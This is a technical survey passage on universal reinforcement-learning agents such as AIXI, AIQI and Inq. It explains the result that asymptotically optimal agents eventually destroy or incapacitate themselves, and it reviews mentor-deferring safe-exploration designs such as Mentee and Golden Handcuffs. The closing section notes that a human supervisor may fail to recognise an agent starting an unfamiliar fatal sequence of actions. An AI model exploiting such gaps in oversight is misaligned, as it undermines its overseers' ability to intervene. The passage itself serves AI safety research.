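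The inequality, however, compares two policies from the same starting point. If they start at the first step, the mirror-image pair prevents any rival from having a vanishing shortfall in all computable environments. If they start at a later step $t$, the weights become the agent's current beliefs, and both policies have to continue from the same history. But Inq's shortfall vanishes after histories that Inq itself has produced. A conclusion about AIXI on the histories it produces would require a rival that could take over from AIXI at any late step and do nearly as well as possible from there.

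No policy can take over from AIXI after any history and approach optimal behavior in every computable environment. Suppose AIXI has been playing "up" for a long time, and its history fits both $\mu$ and an environment where a long run of "down" now unlocks the higher reward. A policy that takes over at this point loses at least 1/8 in $\mu$ if it makes a long run of "down", and at least 1/4 in the other environment if it never does. With a constant horizon, these losses do not shrink over time. Lattimore and Hutter explain that the self-optimizing property is much more demanding than strong asymptotic optimality because it requires convergence on every history. Their own weakly optimal agent cannot have even a weak version of the property, because it "must be allowed to choose its actions itself".

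The theorem still helps when the history comes from a policy that explores enough, and Inq relies on this whenever it isn't exploring. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* lists self-optimization among AIXI's properties without mentioning how much this depends on which policy produced the history. It also suggests adding exploration such as Thompson sampling, which does learn to act optimally, at least in mean.

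### An agent without a model of the world

All of these agents predict their environment and then plan. *A Model-Free Universal AI* shows that neither is necessary for a slightly weaker guarantee. Its agent, AIQI, predicts only the discounted reward it will receive over the next $H$ steps if it takes a given action and then follows its usual policy. It takes the action with the highest predicted reward, except that with a small fixed probability $\tau$ it picks an action at random.

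With suitable settings, AIQI is *strongly asymptotically ε-optimal*, meaning that with probability 1, its value eventually stays within about $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.95$, predicting rewards 149 steps ahead and acting at random once in 2,000 steps is enough. The 2011 proof rules out strong asymptotic ε-optimality for deterministic policies, including AIXI, whenever $\varepsilon$ is below 1/4.

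AIQI does not have to decide when to explore, because it never stops acting at random. If there are two actions, a random run of six "downs" has a probability of at least $(0.00025)^6$, or about $2\times10^{-22}$, at every age, so such runs never stop occurring. The random actions also keep the agent's performance slightly short of optimal.

AIQI's rewards depend on its future actions, which depend on its predictions, so the theorem also requires AIQI's initial hypotheses to include the true pattern of rewards under its own policy. This condition is called a *grain of truth*, and Inq does not need it. One known way to meet it uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it.

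The same proof technique works for Self-AIXI, an agent from 2023 that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them. The original proof of its optimality relied on assumptions that nobody had justified. Self-AIXI is also strongly asymptotically ε-optimal if it takes random actions at a fixed rate, and the new proof doesn't need those assumptions.

Unlike AIXI, AIQI does not learn well from another agent's history. Suppose a task consists of short episodes. Each episode ends with a reward of 1 if every action was action 1, 0 if the first action was action 1 but a later one was not, and 0.3 if the first action was anything else. The previous agent often started with action 1 but kept playing it to the end only 15% of those times. From this record, AIQI learns that starting with action 1 yields 0.15 on average and starting with anything else yields 0.3 (before discounting), so it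 avoids action 1. AIXI would learn the rule of the task from the same record and play action 1 throughout.

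## Why guaranteed learning leads an agent into traps

In the heaven-and-hell example, an agent in hell counts as asymptotically optimal because no policy could do better from there. Lattimore and Hutter point out that PAC algorithms, which limit how often a learner does noticeably worse than the best policy from its current state, have the same defect wherever some mistakes are permanent.

Suppose an agent chooses at each step between working, which pays 0.9, idling, which pays 0.8, and leaping off a roof, which leads to hell:

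| Policy | Reward per step in the long run | Gap to the best attainable value | Meets both criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always work | 0.9 | 0 | Yes |
| Always idle | 0.8 | 0.1 | No |
| Leap at step 1 | 0 | 0 from step 2 on | Yes |

The agent that leaps meets the criteria and the one that idles does not, although idling earns 0.8 at every step and leaping earns nothing. As Leike points out, the criteria also disregard any finite number of steps. An agent can behave arbitrarily badly for its first billion steps and still meet them, even if by then it can no longer earn any worthwhile reward.

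Leike argued informally that in environments with traps, there may be no agent that is asymptotically optimal and also stays out of the traps. A trap might contain hidden treasure, so an agent that has to learn the best behavior everywhere has to look inside. In wording that Leike credits to the philosopher Toby Ord, either the agent "gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal". *AIXIjs* likewise says that the agent must be "sufficiently gung-ho" in its exploration to fall into traps eventually. This was a setback for the search for an optimality criterion, because Leike had found asymptotic optimality to be the only one that some agents meet, others fail, and the choice of prior does not affect.

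Ord's wording is slightly too strong. In Hutter's mirror-image heaven-and-hell environments, the agent faces the trap only once, and if it happens to choose the other action, it goes to heaven and is never in danger again. In "Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent" (2020), Cohen and colleagues worked out what does follow.

### The assumption that there is no heaven

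Their theorem makes one assumption about the true environment $\mu$. In the long run, the agent's value must stay below 1 by some margin:

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} V^\pi_\mu(h_t) < 1 \quad\text{with probability 1.}$$

Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven Assumption. It allows rewards of 1, even infinitely many. For example, suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 on the first 49 of every 50 steps and 0 on the fiftieth, whatever the agent does. With $\gamma=0.95$, the agent's value never rises above 0.996, so the assumption holds.

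Without the assumption, an agent could already be set to receive almost the maximum reward forever. It would have nothing better to look for, so it could stop exploring and still be optimal. Designers could in principle use this by permanently giving an agent near-maximal reward, provided the agent could recognize that they had done so. But Cohen and colleagues observe that this would basically freeze the agent's policy. They also state that the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time keep trying everything even when a heaven is within reach.

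### Why the agent has to try everything again and again

For example, an agent might earn a reward of 0.8 per step at a workbench that has a button. Each press of the button forfeits that step's reward and has a 1% chance of destroying the agent. The agent has pressed it three times, survived, and gained nothing.

Suppose a strongly asymptotically optimal agent now leaves the button alone for good. Let $\nu$ be an environment that copies $\mu$ until the fourth press and gives reward 1 forever from that press on. The program for $\nu$ is the program for $\mu$ with a counter and one extra instruction, so $\nu$ is computable and the agent has to perform well in it too. Since the agent never presses a fourth time, it receives the same percepts with the same probabilities in $\nu$ as in $\mu$, and its value is at most 0.8 in both. But in $\nu$ it could get a value of 1 at any step by pressing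 the button. Its value therefore always stays at least 0.2 below the optimum, which contradicts the assumption that it is strongly asymptotically optimal.

The same argument applies after any number of useless presses, not just three. Even after a million, the next press leads to heaven in some computable environment. The agent therefore presses the button infinitely often, unless something stops it.

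The general version is the *try-everything lemma*. It applies to any kind of situation that a program can recognize from the history, any computable deterministic policy, and any number of steps $m$. If the situation keeps recurring, then with probability 1 a strongly asymptotically optimal agent follows the policy from that situation for $m$ steps in a row infinitely often.

For plans of more than one step, the proof has to deal with discounting, which can make a distant heaven nearly worthless. If a plan takes 100 steps without reward and $\gamma=0.95$, the heaven at its end is worth only 0.006 at the start, too little to justify leaving the workbench. Cohen and colleagues solve this by induction on the length of the plan. By the argument above, the agent takes the first step infinitely often, since for all it knows that step alone leads to heaven. Now suppose it carries out the first $m-1$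 steps infinitely often but completes the whole plan only three times. Then it is infinitely often one step away from a fourth completion, and in the environment that grants heaven on the fourth completion, its best attainable value at each of those moments is 1. If it kept turning back, it would violate the criterion in that environment. So the agent completes plans of every length, however short its horizon.

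A randomizing agent can meet the strong criterion by making each test less likely than the last, but the tests still happen, and a fatal one does the same harm however unlikely it was.

### From the lemma to destruction

Let $E$ be any event that may or may not occur in the agent's history, such as the agent's destruction. Cohen and colleagues call $E$ *accessible infinitely often* if there are

- a situation that a program can recognize and that recurs infinitely often,
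- a computable plan of some fixed length $k$, and
- a fixed probability $\varepsilon>0$,

such that carrying out the plan from that situation always has a chance of more than $\varepsilon$ of bringing $E$ about. Otherwise, $E$ *becomes inaccessible*. In the example, the situation is being at the workbench, the plan is to press the button, $k$ is 1 and $\varepsilon$ can be anything below 1%.

The theorem says that, under the No Heaven Assumption, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent sees every event either happen or become inaccessible, with probability 1. The proof takes only a few lines once the lemma is in place. If $E$ stays accessible, the agent carries out the plan infinitely often. Some of these attempts may overlap, but infinitely many do not, and each of those leaves at most a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the remaining chance that $E$ never happens. Hence

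$$P(E\text{ has not happened after } n \text{ attempts})\;\le\;(1-\varepsilon)^n\;\to\;0 .$$

For an agent that risks destruction at each attempt, the chance of survival falls as follows:

| Risk per attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 1,000,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% | less than $10^{-400}$ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | less than $10^{-400}$ |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 37% |

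As long as the risk stays above a fixed positive level, lowering it delays the agent's destruction but does not prevent it. If the risk shrinks fast enough from one attempt to the next, the agent may survive. With risks of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of surviving all the attempts is exactly 1/2. No fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ then bounds the risks from below, so destruction counts as inaccessible under the theorem.

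The agent can't escape by keeping away from the danger. Suppose the button is in another room, ten steps from the bench. Then "walk to the other room and press" is an eleven-step plan that starts from a situation the agent is in all the time, so the lemma also applies to this plan. A change in the world, such as a locked door or a button that wears out, would help.

The theorem doesn't depend on any particular definition of destruction, which Cohen and colleagues regard as a strength. Destruction could mean receiving reward 0 forever, or entering a state in which the agent's actions no longer affect its observations or rewards. Both definitions have awkward cases. For example, an agent might start a copy of itself on another machine before the original stops receiving rewards, and on some views of personal identity it would not have been destroyed. For skeptical readers, they describe a definition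 based on the reader's own judgment. It models the reader's brain as a probability distribution over answers, and includes every history for which that brain would say with a probability above 0.9 that the agent seems to have been destroyed. Nobody could write this definition out, but it specifies a definite set of histories, and the theorem holds for it.

Cohen and colleagues call an agent *incapacitated* if destruction becomes inaccessible to it. They concede that the word would be odd for a chess program, which loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself. For an advanced agent in the real world, however, they argue that having no way to destroy itself would mean a huge loss of capacity. They compare this to mental hospitals, where staff know that a patient can do fatal harm with a pen. The argument is plausible for an agent that acts freely in the world, since almost anything useful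 is also dangerous in some combination. But the formal condition is milder than the word suggests. If someone removes the button from the workbench and there is no other danger, the agent counts as incapacitated but still earns 0.8 per step.

### The version for weak optimality

A weakly asymptotically optimal agent may neglect opportunities that become rare enough. Cohen and colleagues say that a situation occurs *regularly* if the fraction of steps at which it occurs does not approach zero. A situation that arises every thousandth step is regular, but one that arises only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on is not, even though it recurs forever.

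If the button works only at those square-numbered steps, a weakly optimal agent with $\gamma = 0.95$ may ignore it forever. In the environment where the next press leads to heaven, the agent forgoes a lot of value just before each opportunity, but the opportunities are about 2,000 steps apart by step one million, and the average loss tends to zero. A strongly optimal agent can't ignore the button forever, because its loss must tend to zero at those steps too.

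The same proof, with regular situations in place of merely recurring ones, shows that a weakly asymptotically optimal agent tries every plan infinitely often. Every event then either happens or stops being regularly accessible, again with probability 1. The attempts can be rare, since $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ tends to zero however much time passes between attempts.

Meeting only the weak criterion therefore doesn't protect BayesExp from traps, unless the dangers around it become ever rarer. The theorem doesn't automatically cover Thompson sampling, whose proved guarantee is optimality in mean, but Cohen and colleagues claim separately that it also tries everything.

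### How long it takes, and which way it ends

The theorem gives the outcome probability 1 but doesn't specify when it will happen. Suppose one agent at the workbench presses the button with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, and another presses it with probability $t^{-1/6}$. Both press infinitely often if they survive, and the expected loss from testing shrinks to zero for both. The first agent has an 81% chance of being intact after a billion steps, and that chance doesn't fall to 1% until about step $10^{200}$. The second has only a 2% chance of surviving its first 1,000 steps.

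The criteria ignore any finite period, so Inq, the strongly optimal agent that explores at random in proportion to what it expects to learn, could follow a harmless routine for its first $10^{20}$ steps and still be strongly asymptotically optimal. It would then keep running longer than any real machine could. This is a weak defense of the criterion, though, because the endless testing that sets off hidden traps also finds hidden rewards. Until that testing starts, the agent learns nothing except by accident and gets no benefit from its guarantee.

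The theorem also leaves open whether destruction or incapacitation comes first. Suppose the workbench has a second button, and each press of it has a 10% chance of permanently disabling the first. An agent that presses the two buttons equally often, in random order, is destroyed with probability 1/11 and otherwise ends up safe. If the two percentages are swapped, the theorem still holds, but the agent is destroyed with probability 10/11.

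The result applies to good events as much as to bad ones. An asymptotically optimal agent that can keep trying to find a cure for a disease either finds one or loses the ability to look for one. Destruction is special because it usually ends the agent's access to all other events. Asymptotic optimality doesn't determine whether an agent that tries everything will make the discoveries it could make before an accident stops it from making them.

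Even with these limits, the result goes beyond what researchers already knew, which was that agents designed for low regret in ergodic environments fall into traps when traps exist. Asymptotic optimality, unlike regret, does not count past losses, so one might have hoped that such a lenient criterion would let an agent be cautious. Cohen and colleagues call their theorem a "fundamental negative result" for research on safe exploration and say that they know of no other significant one.

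### Trusting that the world is stable

People learn a great deal without testing everything. Someone who trusts that the laws of physics are stable doesn't have to jump off a roof every few years to check that gravity still works. This is a sound objection to asymptotic optimality as an ideal, but it doesn't contradict the theorem. The theorem covers only agents that cannot exclude any computable environment in advance, and this person has already excluded every environment in which the next jump leads to permanently high reward.

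As a boy, one of the three researchers behind the theorem used to wonder if he could fly by leaping from somewhere high enough. He never tried it and doubted it would work, but it bothered him that he might constantly be missing out on something enormous. If the environment could be any computable one, that worry is justified, and no finite amount of evidence removes it. He was still right not to jump, which suggests that guaranteed learning is the wrong criterion for an agent.

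An agent could have the more modest aim of being optimal only in environments whose rules never change. If each of two buttons always has the same effect, the agent learns all it needs to know by pressing each one once. The try-everything lemma then fails, because the class no longer contains an environment where the fourth press of a button has a different effect from the first three. However, the agent still has to press each button once, and a single press may destroy it. To avoid a fatal first press, the agent must be able to infer something about an untried action from the ones it has tried.

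Cohen and colleagues warn that the usual, much stronger assumption of ergodicity may have led reinforcement learning "entirely astray" in preparing agents for dangerous environments. An algorithm designed for normally distributed noise often does only slightly worse on real noise, but one designed as if every mistake were reversible may fail catastrophically in the real world because it disregards irreversible mistakes.

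### Exploring only where mistakes are recoverable

An agent with a good model of the world could instead explore freely, but only where its model predicts that it can return. Cohen and colleagues list several existing approaches to safe exploration, including methods that take only actions which probably allow a return to the current state, or which probably lead to states similar to those already seen.

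An agent that always requires a way back gives up asymptotic optimality. Suppose it is in a room that gives a reward of 0.6 per step and has a door that opens only once and only from the inside. The agent's model assigns a 99% chance that the other side gives 0.9 per step forever and a 1% chance that it gives nothing. The expected reward for going through is 0.891 per step, so a Bayes-optimal agent would go. The agent that requires a way back stays and probably forgoes a third of the attainable reward. Whether that is too cautious depends on what the 1% chance represents.

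The other difficulty is obtaining the model. For every action that has been harmless so far, some computable environment makes it fatal next time, so an agent can judge an action recoverable only if its prior already discounts such environments. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, show what assumptions of this kind can achieve. They start from the "Heaven or Hell problem", a relative of Hutter's mirror-image pair, in which one of two actions brings unlimited gain, the other brings unlimited loss, and an agent that knows nothing more can only guess. Their remedy is to assume that similar inputs have similar consequences.

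At each step, the agent sees an input $x$, which is a point in space, and either abstains or commits. If it abstains, it gets a reward of 0 and learns nothing. If it commits, it follows a policy that it learned earlier, which pays at most 1 but can lose any amount. Inputs near the origin are the familiar ones, and committing is profitable at the origin itself. The average reward $r(x)$ for committing can't change faster than a fixed rate $L$:

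$$|r(x)-r(x')|\le L\,\|x-x'\| .$$

If $L=1$, committing at a distance of 2 from the origin can lose at most 2 on average, while committing at a distance of 1,000 could lose almost 1,000. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm commits only within a trusted region around the origin, and only where its evidence does not show that committing is harmful. The region is larger for agents that will act for longer, since they can tolerate a larger loss from a single mistake. If the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the algorithm's average regret per step tends to zero as the number of steps grows. An algorithm that always commits at the first step, as standard methods do when they begin by trying every action once, can have an infinite expected loss from that step if very distant inputs are common enough to make the expected distance infinite.

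None of this conflicts with the try-everything lemma, because the assumptions exclude the environments that the lemma relies on. The reward for an input never changes, so no heaven can appear on the fourth attempt. The agent's choices don't affect which inputs come next, so an action can cause a large loss but can't put the agent in a state it cannot leave. Abstaining is always safe, whereas some computable environments send an agent to hell for doing nothing. The guarantee also weakens quickly as the number of dimensions grows, and Liaw and Plaut consider it most meaningful when there are few.

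They also prove that caution isn't enough if every input is unfamiliar. Suppose the agent acts for 1,000 steps, with $L=1$ and every input at a distance of 1,000. Committing might gain 1 every time or lose 999 every time, and the agent has no closer input on which to find out which is true. A single commitment loses 999 in the bad case, and never committing forgoes 1,000 in the good case. If the two cases are equally likely, the expected regret is about 500 or more whatever the agent does, and it grows in proportion to the number of steps if the distance does too. Liaw and Plaut advise abstaining every time in such a setting.

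## Agents that leave risky exploration to a mentor

An agent that cannot tell whether an untried action is fatal can ask a *mentor* who knows. In Hutter's mirror-image pair of heaven and hell, an agent on its own can only guess, but a mentor who knows which world it is can make the right choice for the agent. Several researchers have designed such agents since 2019. Most of these agents aim to do as well as the mentor rather than learn the best behavior everywhere.

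### Mentee

After proving that asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated, Cohen and colleagues proposed an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor act. When it acts for itself, it maximizes expected reward as AIXI does. It also has a prior over the mentor's possible policies and updates this prior only on actions the mentor has chosen.

At each step, Mentee hands over control with probability

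$$\sum_{m\ge 1}\frac{q_m}{m(m+1)},\qquad\text{where}\quad q_m=\frac1m\sum_{k<m}\min\left(\frac{\eta\,G_{m,k}}{m},\,1\right).$$

Here $\eta$ is a constant and $G_{m,k}$ is the information about the world and the mentor together that the agent expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain by letting the mentor act for $m$ steps. Including stretches that began a few steps ago makes Mentee likely to continue one that it still expects to be informative. Each $q_m$ is at most 1 and the fractions $1/(m(m+1))$ add up to 1, so the total cannot exceed 1.

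Cohen and colleagues prove two theorems for agents with a bounded effective horizon, assuming that the priors include the true environment and the mentor's true policy. With probability 1, the chance of deferring tends to zero, and

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\left[V^{\text{Mentee}}_\mu(h_t)-V^{\text{mentor}}_\mu(h_t)\right]\ge 0 .$$

Mentee's probability of deferring goes to zero for the same reason that Inq's probability of exploring does. Both of Mentee's priors have finite entropy, which limits how much it can expect to learn. If their total entropy is 1,000 bits, Mentee can expect at most 100 lessons worth 10 bits each. The probability of deferring depends on how much Mentee expects to learn, so it shrinks as less remains to be learned.

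Once Mentee has almost nothing left to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict how much reward it would get by following the mentor. Its predictions about its own policy also become accurate, because of on-policy convergence. Since it chooses the policy with the highest predicted value, it cannot keep doing noticeably worse than the mentor, and it may do better.

The trap theorem doesn't apply to Mentee because Mentee doesn't aim to be optimal in every computable environment. If the mentor never presses the dangerous button at the workbench, Mentee can leave it alone too and still do as well as the mentor in all of them.

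However, Mentee is safe only in how it explores. Even if the mentor never would, Mentee would go through the one-way door in the earlier example, which has a 99% chance of leading to a better room and a 1% chance of leading to no reward ever again. If the door led to no reward, Mentee would still satisfy the theorem, because the theorem compares it with a mentor who starts from the same situation, and a mentor stuck behind the door would earn nothing either.

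### A test in a grid with traps

Cohen and colleagues tested an approximation of Mentee in a 10-by-10 grid. Each cell held a trap with probability 0.2, and entering a trap gave a reward of −30 at every step forever after. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. All the learning agents used $\gamma=0.99$ and a planning horizon of six steps.

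Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and its mentor. It deferred to the mentor in about one in 15 steps (0.067 ± 0.025). The other three learners explored until they fell into traps.

A single run that ends early in a trap lowers a 20-run average by about 1.5 per step, twice what a perfect agent could earn at a dispenser. The comparison with the other learners therefore mostly reflects which agents fell into traps. The comparison with the mentor is more informative because it shows that Mentee uses dispensers that a random walker merely passes.

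This is a toy world whose mentor knows where every trap is, which few real mentors do. The prior was also unusually helpful, because every learner started by giving a cell a 1/4 chance of holding a trap, the same as its chance of being empty, a wall or a dispenser. Entering an untested cell therefore had an expected immediate reward of about −7, which gave Mentee good reason to avoid such cells when acting for itself. The experiment doesn't test what Mentee would do with a prior that underestimates the danger.

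### Pessimism about unprecedented events

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, make the agent cautious even when it acts for itself. Their agent ranks environments by their current probability and takes the most probable ones until together they cover more than a share $\beta$ of its beliefs. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case in this set, $\mathcal M^\beta$:

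$$\pi^\beta=\arg\max_\pi\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal M^\beta}V^\pi_\nu(h).$$

At the one-way door, an agent with $\beta=0.95$ considers only the environment with the better room and goes through. With $\beta=0.995$, it must also consider the environment with 1% probability, in which going through is worth nothing, so it stays and earns 0.6.

An agent this cautious would rarely learn anything new by itself, so it also has a mentor. At each step, it samples an environment and a mentor policy from its beliefs, and defers to the mentor if the sampled mentor would earn more than the agent's own worst case plus a random positive amount. It also defers if its worst case is zero for every action. As with Mentee, the chance of deferring tends to zero and the agent's value ends up at least as high as the mentor's.

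The new result concerns safety. Let $E$ be any event that a program can recognize fast enough, given the computing limits that define the agent's class of environments. With probability at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

the agent never causes $E$ for the first time. Either the mentor does or $E$ never happens. Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true environment, and $c_E$ is the relative weight of a twin that behaves identically until $E$ happens and then gives reward 0 forever.

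Until $E$ happens, both environments make the same predictions, so no evidence can change the odds between them. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the twin stays in the set the agent considers, and any action that would cause $E$ has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then either takes another action or defers to the mentor.

Under a dogmatic prior, the same kind of twin keeps AIXI from ever finding a better policy. With a mentor, the threat of hell is useful, because the mentor can still take the actions the agent avoids. Nobody has to describe $E$ to the agent, since the set contains a twin for every simple event.

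The required pessimism can be extreme. If the true environment has weight $w(\mu)=2^{-30}$ and $c_E=2^{-10}$, a 99% guarantee needs $1-\beta$ to be about $10^{-14}$. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first. If that raised the weight to 1/2, $1-\beta$ could be about $5\times10^{-6}$.

### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies this design. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is large. An agent used to good rewards then has little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose. It acts as AIXI would with this prior, except that it hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value is −1 or less. With $L=1{,}000$ and a routine that gives a reward of 0.6, a 0.16% chance of receiving $-L$ forever is enough to make the agent hand over control.

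The agent also hands control to a mentor at random, to learn what its mentors know. At step $t$ it does this with probability $t^{-1/3}$, and each handover lasts $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps. With $\gamma=0.95$, these random handovers take up about 32% of the time around step one million, 6.5% around step one billion and 0.9% around step one trillion.

Unlike the 2020 agent, this one comes with a rate of learning. For any $\varepsilon>0$, the expected number of the first $T$ steps at which its value is at least $\varepsilon$ below that of the best mentor grows more slowly than $T^{2/3+\varepsilon}$. (The agent can have several mentors, but this holds only for those it consults often enough.)

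The safety result is that if

$$L\ge 2^{K(E)+C},$$

the agent never causes $E$ before a mentor does. $K(E)$ is the length of the shortest program that recognizes $E$, and $C$ is a constant. The proof uses the fact that a universal prior includes programs that copy the past until some moment and then output $-L$ forever. The shorter the description of that moment, the more weight such programs have, and "the first time $E$ happens" is a short description if $E$ is simple. This guarantee holds with certainty and doesn't depend on how complex the true environment is.

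The protection gradually wears off as precedents for $E$ accumulate. If $L$ is 1,000 times the required minimum, the agent cannot cause $E$ until $E$ has happened at least 36 times. Reaching a simple step number can also count as novel, so with a large enough $L$ the agent might hand control to the mentor at step 1,000,000 because that number has a short description.

Each extra bit of complexity in the events to be guarded against doubles the required $L$. The expected number of times that low value makes the agent defer is at most $\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}$. With $\gamma=0.95$ and $w(\mu)=2^{-20}$, this limit is about 280,000 for $L=1{,}000$. If $K(E)+C$ is 30 bits, $L$ must be about a billion, and the limit rises to about 300 billion. Ebtekar and Cohen also concede that the agent cannot tell good novelty from bad. If an achievement has a simple description but is beyond every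 mentor's ability, the agent will not reach it either.

The agent isn't computable, so any real version would need an approximate predictor. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, examines what happens to such guarantees when a learned model replaces the ideal one. Suppose the model's expected excess prediction loss is $b$ bits per episode on its training distribution. For returns between 0 and 1, the error in a policy's predicted value is then at most

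$$\delta(c)+\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 2}{2}\,c\,b},$$

where $\delta(c)$ is the probability that the policy enters a situation it reaches more than $c$ times as often as the training policy did. With $c=10$ and $b=0.001$, the square-root term is about 0.06. But the returns of a Golden Handcuffs agent range from $-L$ to 1, which multiplies the possible error by $L+1$. For $L=1{,}000$ it is then about 59, far too large for a threshold of −1 to be reliable.

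A stricter threshold can ensure that the approximate agent defers whenever the ideal agent would. But Suwandi also gives a counterexample showing that agreeing with the ideal agent about when to defer does not ensure that the approximate agent avoids the same events.

### Delegation with a guarantee from the first step

Mentee and the two pessimistic agents are guaranteed to match a mentor who starts from the agent's current situation, so they can meet this guarantee even after a disaster. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) instead bounds regret against the best policy followed from the first step, so all the reward an agent loses by falling into a trap counts as regret.

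The trap theorem does not apply because Kosoy considers only a finite number of hypotheses. Each hypothesis consists of a finite-state Markov decision process and a policy for the mentor, which Kosoy calls the advisor. In every hypothesis the advisor must be *ε-sane*, meaning that it never takes an action that destroys long-term value and that in every state it takes some long-term optimal action with probability above $\varepsilon$.

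The agent samples a hypothesis, follows the best policy for it over a fixed interval, and then samples again. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it has not ruled out. If not, it delegates the choice to the advisor. In the mirror-image pair, neither action passes this check at first, because each leads to hell in one of the two worlds. So the agent delegates once, and the advisor's choice reveals which world it is in.

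The agent also learns from what the advisor doesn't do. If pressing the button at the workbench led to heaven, a sane advisor with $\varepsilon=0.05$ would press it more than 5% of the time. After 100 delegations at the bench without a press, the agent can nearly rule out that the button leads to heaven, since the probability of seeing no presses would then be below 0.6%. Mentee can't draw this inference, because its beliefs about the mentor are independent of its beliefs about the world.

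With $N$ hypotheses and $|\mathcal A|$ actions, and with regret scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Kosoy proves that for $\gamma$ close enough to 1,

$$\text{regret}\;\le\; C\left(N^6\ln N\left(\tfrac1\varepsilon+|\mathcal A|\right)(\bar t+1)\right)^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4}.$$

$C$ is a constant and $\bar t$ measures how damaging non-fatal errors can be. Making the agent 10,000 times more patient lowers this bound by a factor of 10 and increases the number of delegations only about tenfold.

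The advisor can therefore be far from optimal. If no action is dangerous, an advisor that acts at random is sane for small enough $\varepsilon$, and the agent still approaches the optimum. But the guarantee takes effect slowly. With 10 hypotheses, two actions, $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\bar t=1$ and $C=1$, the bound falls to 0.1 only when the agent looks about half a trillion steps ahead. The agent also needs the discount factor in advance, because its settings depend on it.

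### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

An agent that lives long enough in a world with finitely many states can ask its mentor about all of them. A real agent may never see exactly the same situation twice, so it has to judge when earlier advice still applies. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies this problem for an agent whose only aim is to avoid catastrophe.

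At each step the agent sees an input $x$, a point in $n$-dimensional space, and either acts or asks the mentor. The payoff $\mu(x,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ avoids catastrophe at that step. The agent never observes payoffs, only the mentor's answers. If $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, the main assumption, called *local generalization*, is that

$$|\mu(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu(x,\pi^m(x'))|\le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

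Here $L$ is a fixed rate, unrelated to the reward in Golden Handcuffs. For example, a doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly as good for a 3.1 mm spot.

This assumption alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that any agent that asks questions on a share of steps that tends to zero can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor never would. In an example with $L=1$, the inputs between 0 and 1 are split into a million equal sections, each with its own correct action. A wrong action has at most a one in two million chance of causing catastrophe. But an agent that asks 10,000 questions in 100 million steps has to guess in at least 99% of the sections. It makes about 50 million wrong choices, and its chance of survival is about four in a million.

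The mentor's policy must therefore also be learnable. If it belongs to a known class simple enough for ordinary online learning, the agent can keep a weighted vote among the candidate policies, ask the mentor at random steps and use the answers to update the weights. It also asks whenever the current input is unfamiliar, meaning far from every stored input for which the mentor recommended the action now leading the vote. It then stores the new input with the mentor's answer but does not change the weights. The vote limits how many errors the agent makes, and asking about unfamiliar inputs limits how much harm each error can do. As the number of steps $T$ grows, both the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor and the fraction of steps on which it asks tend to zero.

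Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this result to earning reward in Markov decision processes with infinitely many states and irreversible moves. They compare the agent and the mentor from the same initial state, each on its own path. If the mentor reaches heaven and the agent hell, the regret is $T-1$. Up to logarithmic factors, both the regret and the number of questions grow no faster than

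$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}.$$

The proof treats a departure from the states the mentor would have reached as a possible catastrophe. If the total probability of such departures is $r$, they can reduce the agent's reward over $T$ steps by at most about $rT$. The loss per step is therefore at most about $r$, which tends to zero.

This approach drops two premises of the trap theorem. The agent aims only to match the mentor, and the world must be fully observable and Markov, with the mentor's advice in one state also applying to similar states. If the fourth press of a button has a different effect from the third, the state must include a count of presses, and a change in that count may make the situation unfamiliar.

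Learning slows drastically as the number of dimensions grows. Reducing the regret per step tenfold takes 10,000 times as many steps with one dimension and $10^{22}$ times as many with ten. The agent also needs a perfect measure of how far a state is from earlier ones. Plaut and colleagues compare this to perfectly detecting unfamiliar inputs, which they call a major open problem. They do not consider the algorithm ready for practical use.

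### What the mentor must be trusted to do

| Agent | What the mentor must do |
|---|---|
| Mentee | Explore without causing a disaster |
| Pessimistic agent (2020) | Never cause the event to be avoided |
| Golden Handcuffs | Never cause that event, even when taking over in an unfamiliar situation |
| Delegative reinforcement learning | Never destroy long-term value, and take an optimal action often enough |
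| Asking for help (2024–2025) | Follow a fixed, learnable policy that is safe and good enough to be worth matching |

These mentors do not have to recognize every danger, which Cohen and colleagues count as an advantage over systems in which a supervisor watches the agent and intervenes. A supervisor may never carry out a complicated, fatal series of actions simply because it is unfamiliar, and may fail to recognize an agent starting it for the same reason.

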